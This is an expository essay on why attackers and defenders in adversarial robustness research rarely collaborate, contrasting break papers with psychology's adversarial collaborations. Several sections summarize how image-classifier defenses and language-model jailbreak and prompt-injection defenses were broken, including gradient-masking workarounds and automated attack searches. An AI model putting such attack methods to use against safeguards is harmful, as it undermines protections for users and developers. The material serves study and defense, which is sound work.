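# Why defenders and attackers rarely collaborate in adversarial robustness research

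## How robustness claims are made and broken, and what an adversarial collaboration is

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Computer scientists have worked on the subject since at least 2004, and much more intensively since 2013, when researchers reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make neural networks misread images. Some researchers propose defenses, methods meant to keep a model correct or safe when someone chooses inputs to defeat it. Others attack those defenses and usually succeed. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for the field, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe that most papers proposing a defense soon turn out to be wrong. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort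 and Ganguli (2026) still describe the problem as unsolved.

Researchers who propose a defense usually learn that it has failed from someone else's paper. Psychologists also have long disputes about experiments, and some have tried to settle them by having the two sides design the deciding test together.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The two pictures look the same to people. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

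The pattern is not random. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is, and the gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value makes the loss grow. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that makes it grow. The amount was about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. One such step hardly matters, but an image at the size these networks commonly take contains some 150,000 values, and the effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, a change of ε to each input can shift the output by as much as εmn, which grows with the number of inputs although no single input moves by more than ε. (Imperceptibility is common but forms no part of the definition, a misunderstanding that *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited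 Humans* (2018) corrects.)

Language models have adversarial inputs too, in the form of text. With a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, that diverts the model from the user's task.

Anyone can fool an image classifier by painting over the whole picture, so researchers who propose a defense have to state which attacks it is meant to withstand. This statement, called the threat model, specifies what attackers may know and change, what resources they may use, and what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defense works, in line with the long-held view in security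 research that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design.

Threat models usually limit what the attacker may change with a norm bound, ε, which is the largest change allowed to an input. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, ε is commonly 8/255, meaning the attacker may raise or lower each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, ε is commonly 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Nicholas Carlini, who by his own count has broken more than 30 published defenses, illustrates the MNIST bound in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024). He brightens all the pixels of a handwritten 7, then darkens them all, then brightens some and darkens others. People still see a 7 each time, but a simple classifier reads the last version as a 0.

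The bound also applies to the attacker. Fooling a model with a larger change than its defenders allowed for may teach the attacker something useful about the model, but it does not break the defense.

### Robust accuracy

The usual score for a defense is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every change the threat model allows. As a formula:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

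Here $n$ is the number of test inputs, $x_i$ is one of them (for a picture, its list of pixel values) and $y_i$ is its correct label. The function $f$ is the model with its defense in place, so $f(x_i+\delta)$ is the label it gives to the altered input. The list $\delta$ contains the change to each pixel value, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest change, and $\varepsilon$ is the norm bound. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up the indicators and dividing by $n$ gives the average.

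Because the formula requires a correct label under every permitted change, a model that labels an image correctly under a million changes and wrongly under one scores zero for that image. With ε set to 0, the formula gives ordinary accuracy, which researchers call clean accuracy. Robust accuracy can be zero even when clean accuracy is high. For example, Salvatore and colleagues examine a network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at ε = 8/255.

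Nobody can check every δ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each with up to 17 permitted settings (eight steps up, eight down, or no change), so the number of allowed versions of a single image can have 3,780 digits. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defenses, explains that computing robustness exactly is intractable in general. Researchers instead run attack algorithms and count the images on which every attack fails. The resulting estimate may be too high but, if the attacks respect the bound, not too low.

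The score also means little without its ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied ε beyond the leaderboard's reference value for one kind of norm, and 17 of the CIFAR-10 defenses moved at least five places in the ranking.

Some defenses come with a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a given radius will alter the model's answer on a particular input. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that certificates and reported robust accuracy fail differently. A single adversarial example inside the radius falsifies a certificate. But a reported robust accuracy of 60% already allows for failures on 40% of images, so an attacker has to bring the average well below the published figure to refute it.

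### How a defense gets broken

Most attacks on image classifiers repeat the panda procedure in small steps, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the picture slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and moves it back inside the norm bound if it has gone outside. An attack often takes hundreds of steps. PGD works only if the gradient indicates which changes will help fool the classifier.

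Gradient masking occurs when a defense hides the gradient that attacks follow, so weak attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Designers can cause it unintentionally. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference relied on it. They traced it to operations without a usable derivative, to randomness, and to very deep computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

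An attacker who suspects masking builds an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defense using knowledge of how it works. A simple one broke Sabre, a defense accepted to a leading 2024 security conference. One version of Sabre's code rounded values to eight levels. A tiny change to a value normally doesn't change what it rounds to, so the gradient was zero, PGD made no progress, and the defense appeared to reach 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, turned off the rounding while computing the attack, turned it back on for the final test, and measured 0% robust accuracy.

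Disputes over defenses tend to follow the same pattern. The defenders publish a paper and release their code. Carlini and colleagues urge them to release the trained model as well, since a conference paper rarely has room for every detail. Having the code saves attackers a lot of work. In the 2018 study of nine defenses, Athalye and his co-authors spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as testing them. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues could get the original code for all thirteen defenses they examined, either publicly or on request. An outsider with the code can study a defense, guess which component stops the existing attacks, and design a new attack to target it without the defenders' help.

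If the attack works, the attackers publish a break paper, which shows that a published defense fails within the threat model it claimed. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the teams behind all thirteen defenses they attacked before submitting their break paper, and offered code or adversarial examples for checking. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not answer the original message. This courtesy comes late, since the defenders can check the result but had no part in choosing the test.

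A 2024 dispute went through all of these stages, and the attackers made a mistake during it. Stanislav Fort, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Salvatore, had proposed a defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere" with Lakshminarayanan. It gives a classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of the classifier's inner layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the official code. They first ran AutoAttack, the standard package of attacks that the defenders had used, and got a robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10, in line with the defenders' own figure for that code.

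A long run of PGD brought this down to 54.0%. The attackers then found that the rule for combining the layers' predictions was masking the gradient. They replaced it with a plain average while computing the attack, then tested the images on the real defense. This lowered the figure to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the defense's randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and further tuning to 11.3%. They used only 100 test images, and results varied by two or three points between runs, but a fall of fifty points is much larger than that variation.

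The first version of the attackers' report contained wrong figures because a bug had produced perturbations ten times larger than the bound allowed. Fort found the bug. The attackers corrected the code, added results from a second group that had been testing the same defense, and thanked Fort for the discovery and for his comments on the text.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts or targets on which an attack achieves its stated goal, but papers differ over which targets to count. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, Zhang and colleagues report a 52% success rate for AutoAttack because the model still classified 47.9% of the images correctly under attack. However, the model misclassified about 36% of the images without any attack. Jung and Szyller count only the images that a model first classifies correctly, and by their definition the same run has a success rate of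 roughly 25%.

The exchange over Sabre ended less amicably than Fort's. Sabre's authors accepted that Carlini's first attack reduced its robust accuracy to 0%, and then changed the defense. Carlini then broke three more versions of the code. In a typical dispute, no one has to provide a frozen defense, one whose code, settings and trained model may not change during testing.

### Adversarial collaboration

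An adversarial collaboration is joint research by people who disagree, who settle the test and its meaning in advance and publish together. The University of Pennsylvania's Adversarial Collaboration Project, which supports such work in the social and behavioral sciences, makes three demands of the participants:

1. They state each other's positions in good faith, so that each side feels the other has described it fairly.
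2. They design together a test that both consider fair and that both agree, before they see the results, could change their minds.
3. They publish the results jointly, whoever turns out to be right.

The project credits the idea to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out a protocol after a dispute about how people judge probabilities. They first advise scholars who are about to criticize a new paper in print, or attempt an "experimental refutation" of it, to consider offering the author a joint study instead. "Experimental refutation" describes a break paper rather well. For deep disagreements, they suggest an arbiter, a neutral person whom both sides trust. The arbiter keeps the record, rules on disputes and may collect the data, and may publish with one side alone if the other refuses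 to cooperate.

Mellers and colleagues offered adversarial collaboration as an alternative to the usual exchange, in which one scholar criticizes a paper in print, its author replies, and the critic responds. Each side chooses its own evidence, and neither has to say beforehand what result would settle the matter. Kahneman, in the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, called this "angry science". He complained that critics go for the weakest argument they can find and that hardly anyone concedes anything in reply. He is not a neutral source, since he had faced such criticism for decades, but the article *Keep your enemies close* contains much the same complaint and adds that contradictory claims can stand unresolved for decades.

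A break paper is as one-sided as a critique, but its main evidence is an attack that the defenders can examine and run themselves. Fort needed neither a protocol nor an arbiter to find the bug. His exchange with Zhang and colleagues partly meets the Pennsylvania demands. The attackers used the defenders' own code and norm bound, which is a reasonable way to state the other side's position fairly. But their report mentions no prior agreement on what robust accuracy would make either side concede, and it lists Fort in its acknowledgments rather than as an author.

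Adversarial collaboration is not routine in psychology either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, call such projects "more the exception than the rule" even in the social sciences. Their list has 17 entries from 1988 to 2024, on subjects from goal setting and loss aversion to parapsychology, and none concerns machine learning. Psychologists do have the advantage of a written procedure and some experience using it.

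Robustness researchers settle disputes by unilateral refutation, whereas another field has developed a procedure for joint tests. One explanation is that attackers don't need a partner, because a valid counterexample within the claimed threat model refutes a robustness claim whether or not the defenders agreed to the test. Advocates of adversarial collaboration would reply that rivals find it harder to explain a result away when they have agreed beforehand on the test and how to interpret it, and that robustness researchers are missing something by not trying it. Guidelines, benchmarks and contests may also provide agreed rules for everyone at once, so that rivals don't have to work together.

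## The case for the unilateral break: one valid counterexample refutes the claim

Carlini writes that in most fields, a researcher who thinks a colleague is wrong can only complain and hope someone listens, but in security "you can just break it". If that is right, a critic needs a precise claim and, preferably, the code, but gains very little from working with the defenders.

### What one input refutes

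A claim that a classifier is robust on a particular image covers every permitted version of that image, so one misclassified version makes the claim false. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker therefore has to demonstrate one way past a defense, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

A sceptic can check a counterexample in seconds, even if the search for it took weeks. Given the original image, its correct label, the altered image and the defended model, the sceptic subtracts one image from the other to confirm that no pixel value changed by more than ε, then runs the model on the altered image and compares its output with the correct label. The sceptic needn't trust the attacker or know how the attacker found the image, just as anyone can check a proposed factor of a very large number by dividing.

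Defenses that use randomness need a little more care, because the model may give different answers to the same image. For two such defenses, Athalye and his co-authors also used a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the model got the altered image wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy still fell to 0% for one defense and below 10% for the other.

A single adversarial example refutes the claim only for the image it came from. A reported robust accuracy normally already allows for some failures, so attackers who want to refute the figure have to collect many examples and count them.

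### Why attacks give only an upper bound

Let $r_i$ be the indicator in the formula for robust accuracy, which is 1 if image $i$ keeps its correct label under every permitted change and 0 otherwise. In general nobody knows these values. What researchers can record is $s_i$, which equals 1 if the model labelled image $i$ correctly under every attack tried so far, and 0 if some attack succeeded. An image that withstands all permitted changes also withstands the ones somebody happened to try, so $r_i$ is never larger than $s_i$, and

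$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i .$$

A successful attack shows that $s_i$ and $r_i$ are both 0. After a failed attack, $s_i$ stays at 1, and $r_i$ could still be 0 or 1. Further attacks can lower the right-hand side but never raise it.

Suppose a research team attacks its own defense on 1,000 images and reports that 900 survive. The true robust accuracy on those images is then at most 90%. A critic finds valid changes that fool the model on 850 of the 900. Only 50 images have now survived both sets of attacks, so the robust accuracy is at most 5%. The critic did not need the team's agreement to show this. The team may also have run its own attack correctly, since that attack did fail on 900 images. If the critic had found nothing, the bound would have stayed at 90%, but the true figure could still have been zero.

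The same reasoning applies to combining attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to check, for each image, whether any attack worked before averaging across images. Two attacks might each defeat half of the images. The defense then still holds on 50% of the images if both attacks defeat the same half, but on none if they defeat opposite halves.

Random testing is a poor substitute for attacking. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker trying to cause it may find it quickly.

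Computer security researchers had identified the same asymmetry by a different route. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observes that people can declare a system insecure after seeing it fail, but that no observation allows them to declare it secure. He had used a six-character, lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't show that the password is safe, because the bad outcome may not have happened yet. Herley worries mainly that nobody can refute the claim that a precaution is *necessary*, so precautions accumulate. But a robustness claim is that a defense is *sufficient* under stated conditions, and Herley accepts that a single failure can correct claims of that kind.

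Cryptographers give another reason for leaving the attack to outsiders. In *Schneier's Law*, the security writer Bruce Schneier says that anyone, however clueless, can create an algorithm that he himself can't break, and that the mistake is to treat this as evidence that nobody can. Charles Babbage had noticed by 1864 that amateur codemakers were convinced nobody could break their ciphers. Schneier's *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* describes a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day, then broke the client's repaired version in two days.

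### The gray image

Some robustness claims can be refuted without running an attack. Sabre, the 2024 defense from the previous section, had a reported accuracy of over 60% on the handwritten digits of MNIST at ε = 0.5. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of middle gray. An attacker with this bound can therefore turn any digit into the same solid gray square.

Once that has happened, the classifier receives identical inputs and cannot tell which digit each of them used to be. Whatever label it gives to gray, it gives to all of them. With $n_k$ test images in class $k$, and ten classes of equal size,

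$$\mathrm{RA}(0.5)\;\le\;\max_k\frac{n_k}{n}=\frac{1}{10}.$$

A classifier that picks a label for the gray square at random does no better on average. (The ten digits are not quite equally common in MNIST's test set, which raises the ceiling by about one percentage point.) The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or was trained, so it applies to every possible defense. Carlini concludes that a figure of 60% can only result from a mistake in the evaluation. He and his co-authors had published the gray-square argument in their 2019 guidelines, five years before the conference accepted the paper.

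People can't read a gray square either, so an ε of 0.5 is too large to be a sensible threat model for these images. The reported number is still wrong, but the gray image shows only that the measurement was faulty, not how robust Sabre was at smaller bounds. To find that out, Carlini had to attack Sabre, which took a change to one line of the evaluation code.

The Sabre paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. A threat model allows the attacker to leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the strongest attack can't exceed clean accuracy. The authors replied that their defense removes noise from its inputs. Carlini answered that doing nothing would then be a stronger attack than the ones they had used. A paper at the previous year's conference reported an even odder result. Attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time, although they could change each pixel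 value by up to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A bound of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other.

### Why a failed replication settles less

Psychologists who doubt a published finding can also act unilaterally, by repeating the experiment without the original author's consent, but a failed replication is much less decisive than a valid counterexample. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, imagine a researcher who follows a colleague's methods as closely as she can and gets a different result. She may have made a mistake, or an assistant may have written down a wrong number. The effect may appear only under unidentified conditions, or only for experimenters with years of practice. Even if the original result was wrong, its author can often keep the theory by giving up some background assumption. They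 conclude that no replication is objectively decisive, though many are informative. They quote Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, as conceding that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced".

*The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* sets out the logic of a failed prediction as a syllogism. A theory predicts a finding only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, such as the assumption that a questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure. If the finding fails to appear, either the theory or at least one auxiliary assumption is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. During social psychology's first crisis of confidence, in the 1960s and 1970s, most researchers blamed the assumptions. According to Lakens (2025), in *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology*,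 the dominant belief was that a replication failed because nobody yet fully understood the conditions that produce the effect.

A break depends on auxiliary assumptions too. The altered image has to lie within the bound, its original label has to be correct, and the code under attack has to implement the defense described in the paper. Anyone with the files can check the first by measurement and the second by looking at the image. The third can cause trouble, as it did with Sabre, but comparing the code with the paper usually helps. When Stanislav Fort found that a bug in the attack on his defense had broken the bound, the attackers could fix it and run the attack again, whereas a psychologist who suspects that an unknown condition affected a result has no specific error to fix.

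A careless experimenter can easily fail to replicate an effect, but carelessness makes an attacker less likely to find a valid adversarial example, provided that someone checks the bound. A failed replication is more like a failed attack, which has just as many possible explanations besides robustness, such as too few steps, badly chosen settings, or a masked gradient. Defenders who offer failed attacks as evidence of robustness are relying on ambiguous results.

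In psychology, the usual explanations for a failed replication, that the laboratory or the sample was different, are often weak. *Many Labs 2*, a project discussed in *Kinds of Replication*, repeated 28 findings with 125 samples and 15,305 participants in 36 countries, and 15 of the findings replicated. For the most part an effect either appeared or didn't, and the laboratory or sample made little difference. But it took a very large collaboration to show this, whereas one person can check an adversarial example in an afternoon.

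### What attackers have found

The best evidence for the unilateral break is its record. Athalye and colleagues (2018) took the defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and kept the nine whose authors claimed, without a proof, robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. They attacked each defense under its own threat model, on a dataset its authors had used.

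Athalye and his co-authors defeated six defenses completely, reducing the accuracy of each, when used on its own, to between 0% and 9%. They partly defeated a seventh, Defense-GAN, with an attack that worked on 45% of MNIST images. Some of the defenders had considered stronger attacks and dismissed them. One team, which resized and padded each image at random, had called an attack that covered many more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye's team estimated the average effect from a sample of the choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

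The attacks could not push the accuracy of the remaining two defenses below what was claimed. Both use adversarial training, in which the model learns to correctly label adversarial examples generated during training. The stronger one still labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, at an ε of about 8/255.

By 2020 defenders had become more careful about evaluating their work. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defense papers that included an adaptive attack at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018, and nearly all by the time they wrote. They wanted to know whether the defenses had improved as much as the evaluations, so they chose thirteen recent ones from three leading conferences. When they expected two defenses to fail in the same way, they chose only one. They reported on every defense they chose, including any whose failure was uninteresting. They circumvented all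 thirteen, using only techniques that other researchers had already published.

Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all thirteen doesn't estimate how many defenses in the whole field would fail. They counted a defense as circumvented if they substantially reduced its accuracy from the published level, and they did not always aim for 0%. But they say that most of the thirteen added no robustness over an undefended model.

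More recently, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some of these defenses add warnings or reminders to the model's instructions, and some train the model on known attacks. Others put a separate detector in front of the model, or rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

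The attackers mostly used automated searches, which propose an input, score the model's response, and revise the input accordingly. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. They reached attack success rates above 90% against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Among the exceptions, the automated search still succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, a detector. Against MELON, a defense with a hidden check, it succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% of the time with it. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

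The table gives some of the individual results from the three studies.

| Attackers | Defense | Defenders' figure | Attackers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | PixelDefend, which nudges each image towards more typical ones before classifying it | 46% accuracy | 9% accuracy |
| Athalye and colleagues | Thermometer encoding, which recodes pixel values as strings of ones and zeros, with adversarial training | 80% accuracy | 30% accuracy |
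| Tramèr and colleagues | k-Winners Take All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy |
| Tramèr and colleagues | The Odds are Odd, which tests whether noise changes the model's answer | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% of attacks detected |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection | 2% attack success | 96% attack success |

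Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from 47% to 30% on the same dataset. The defenders had trained their model against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one. Tramèr and his co-authors found the same with k-Winners Take All. Both combinations looked good in the defenders' own figures, so nobody could have seen the problem from those figures.

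The 2025 figures are a little less certain than the others, because deciding whether a language model's output is harmful is partly a matter of judgment. Automated judges can be fooled, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. They also followed each defense's original test procedure where they could, so the rates for different defenses are not comparable. But these doubts seem unlikely to explain a rise from 2% to 96%.

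### Defenses that nobody has broken

A defense may not be robust even if no one has broken it. The 47% for adversarial training is an upper bound, and a better attack could lower it. According to Nasr and colleagues, an evaluation cannot prove that a defense works; evaluators can at most try hard to break it and fail.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates how misleading it can be that a defense has survived testing so far. An automated attacker targeted each defense for 500 rounds. The strongest of the defenses that rely on the model's own judgment held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. An evaluator who stopped after 200 rounds would have reported that these defenses withstood every attack.

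One defense in that study, a filter on the model's outputs, did hold, leaking nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks are treated as independent trials, a standard statistical rule puts the failure rate below about 1 in 5,000, with 95% confidence. Somebody who has to choose a defense today should probably prefer the filter. But that estimate applies only to further attacks of the same kind, and an adaptive attacker aims to find a different kind.

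A defense may also survive because nobody has tried very hard to break it. Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-evaluates earlier defenses for every ten that propose new ones. Unilateral breaks rely on volunteers, and Carlini was surprised in 2024 that dozens of people weren't racing to break the defenses accepted at the top security conferences. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next one before he did.

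The number of volunteers available to attack defenses may become less of a constraint. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defenses on their own. In *Claudini* (2026), the attack algorithms that AI agents devised against language models outperformed more than thirty existing methods. More attacks would tighten the upper bounds on robustness but would still not provide a lower bound.

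For that, researchers need a proof. But Carlini and colleagues note that proofs usually cover only a specific set of images, and that checking even a modest network is often computationally intractable. When they wrote in 2019, the guarantees available for most defenses were too small to be much use. The best defenses without proofs often had an estimated robustness orders of magnitude better than anything researchers could certify, but the next attacker might halve that estimate.

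### Whether breaks only destroy

Breaking defenses is easier than building them, and a field that rewards breaking them may end up with a long list of failures and little else. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complain in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers keep devising new attacks while work on defenses has stalled, and that a decade of research has brought secure AI applications hardly any closer.

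The stall is real, but the attackers may not have caused it. If nobody breaks a defense that doesn't work, other researchers may build on it without knowing that it fails. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) makes a more general case for counterexamples. It proposes that security claims should develop through falsification, as Popper said scientific theories do, and through proofs and refutations, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos said even mathematical theorems do. On this account, a break is useful if it leads to a better claim, so attackers should explain why a defense failed as well as show that it did.

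The main break papers try to explain as well as refute. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs for defenders to look for in their own results. For instance, if a one-step attack does better than a many-step one, or if random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed, the gradient-based attack isn't working properly. Tramèr and colleagues thought readers had learned too little from earlier break papers, which usually presented only the final, successful attack. So they described their first guesses and dead ends for each of the thirteen defenses, set exercises for the reader, and released their code. They also declined to call the ideas behind the broken defenses worthless, since better versions of some might yet help.

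*Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) shows a whole attack session of about two hours. Carlini published it because he thought his usual short papers weren't much use for teaching. Even trivial breaks can be worth publishing. An interviewee on The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind* explained that the people who know how easy these attacks are don't normally write papers saying so, so everyone else never finds out.

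Defenders changed their habits after all this teaching, and adaptive evaluations became more common between 2017 and 2020. But the thirteen failures show that their defenses didn't hold up much better. Many defenders had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier break without altering it to fit the new defense. The habits also didn't carry over to language models. Nasr and colleagues judged in 2025 that defenders there were evaluating their work less well than researchers on image classifiers had a decade earlier, often by running a fixed list of old attacks.

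Some defenders have since begun attacking their own defenses. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) proposes a defense and tests it with an adaptive attack. Across four defenses and two models, the attack success rate rose by 8 to 40 percentage points when the attacker could retry after a failure. The proposed defense still had the lowest rate on both models. Its authors released the attacks they found, including 664 that succeeded against a defended model.

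## The case for agreeing on tests in advance: what psychology's experience shows

Psychologists rarely have anything as decisive as an adversarial example, which a sceptic can check without trusting whoever found it. Their evidence comes mostly from experiments, which one side of the dispute has usually designed. Kahneman thought the two sides should design them together. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark have since taken up his argument, and there is now enough experience to judge it.

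### The argument for joint design

Kahneman disliked "angry science" partly because it is unpleasant, but he also thought most critiques were intellectually useless. They usually refute a caricature of the opposing position, so its best version goes untested.

Experiments can be just as one-sided. Kahneman argues that theorists tend to pick experiments they expect to support their view, without fully realizing it. Even if every experiment were honest and every result were reported and replicated, the two sides could still end up with contradictory bodies of evidence.

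American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025), an essay in favour of adversarial collaboration, uses a similar point to explain why recent reforms in psychology don't go far enough. Many researchers now preregister their studies, publishing their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting data. This makes it harder to adjust the analysis until the desired result appears. But researchers can still choose a favourable method, and nobody on the team has to argue for a different one.

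In a joint study, each side pushes for experiments that could prove the other wrong, and neither can rig the design because both have to accept it. According to the Adversarial Collaboration Project, rivals also check whether each other's hypotheses are falsifiable and whether the final interpretation fits the findings. A little evidence that these checks work comes from Isch and colleagues' survey of people who had taken part in such projects, including three arbiters. Arbiters can see which choices each team would have made on its own, and these three thought those choices could easily have produced confident and contradictory results.

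### How the instructions explained a dispute about goals

The first published case in psychology dates from 1988, before the practice had a name. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people do better at a task if they help set the goal. Latham's experiments suggested that participation made little difference, while Erez's suggested that it mattered. Edwin Locke acted as mediator.

*It was science at its best*, a retrospective for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how Latham and Erez worked. Each reviewed the other's studies. Then, with Locke present, they looked for differences in procedure that might explain the conflicting results, and found five. Latham's tasks seemed more important than Erez's. Erez's participants discussed goals in groups of five or six, while Latham's dealt with a single supervisor or experimenter. Half of Erez's participants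 had set their own goals before they received new ones. Erez worked in Israel and Latham in North America. They also gave participants different instructions.

Erez and Latham each designed two experiments, and research assistants ran all four. The difference in their instructions mattered most. Erez had told people only what score to reach. Latham had thanked them for taking part, explained the purpose of the work, and called the goal difficult but attainable. Latham, Erez and Locke named the two approaches "tell" and "tell and sell". Selling people a goal worked as well as letting them help to set it, so participation had looked powerful in Erez's experiments largely because the alternative was so curt. Four other differences, including goal difficulty, affected people's commitment to the goal but not their performance.

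The three explained why two competent researchers kept getting opposite results, though they did not resolve every disagreement and each wrote a separate comment on the findings. Neither researcher could easily have found the explanation alone, because their published articles left out some details of how they ran their experiments.

### The fifteen-point effect

Kahneman had tried to settle a disagreement in a similar way some years earlier, with less success. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had run a series of experiments on apparent motion. Most of the experiments had worked, but the couple disagreed about the role of attention in the effect. They were due to present the work at a conference in November, and Kahneman suggested that they find out by then which of them was right.

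Kahneman would design an experiment whose result he thought Treisman could not explain, and she would agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he had predicted, and within minutes she would find a plausible explanation of why it was entirely compatible with her view. After this had happened several times, Treisman lost patience and designed a test of Kahneman's theory. He accepted it as fair, but when the result went against him, he rejected the refutation. They gave their talks without resolving the disagreement and took eight more years to publish a paper on the experiments.

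Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seem to become that much cleverer once they have seen a result they don't like. His explanation is that before the experiment, people reason forwards from their theory to its predictions. If the test is a serious one, the theory can accommodate the rival's predicted result only with an extra assumption that is hard to think of in advance, so they provisionally concede that the result would count against them. Once they know the result, they can reason backwards from it to a slightly altered theory, which is much easier.

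Kahneman expected adversaries to go back on their commitments, but he did not think they were being dishonest when they did. As they saw it, their only mistake was accepting a test that didn't prove anything. He therefore expected even successful collaborations to change few minds.

Agreeing on a test in advance doesn't bind rivals if they can explain away a result they had accepted as decisive. But the agreement does leave a record, so other people can compare what the theorists said before the experiment with what they said afterwards.

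### Linda and the protocol

Kahneman's next dispute began when he published a claim that people regret what they did more than what they failed to do. Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec found that old people spend more time regretting what they had not done. Kahneman replied that such regrets are wistful, not intense. The three ran an experiment together and found that long-standing regrets were mostly wistful but sometimes intense, so neither side had been entirely right. Kahneman then wrote a protocol for such collaborations, which Mellers and colleagues revised after a harder case.

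The harder case concerned Linda, a fictional woman who is outspoken, very bright and concerned about discrimination. Most people in an earlier study judged it more probable that Linda was both a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call the mistake a conjunction effect. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky thought people make it because Linda resembles their idea of a feminist bank teller more than their idea of a bank teller.

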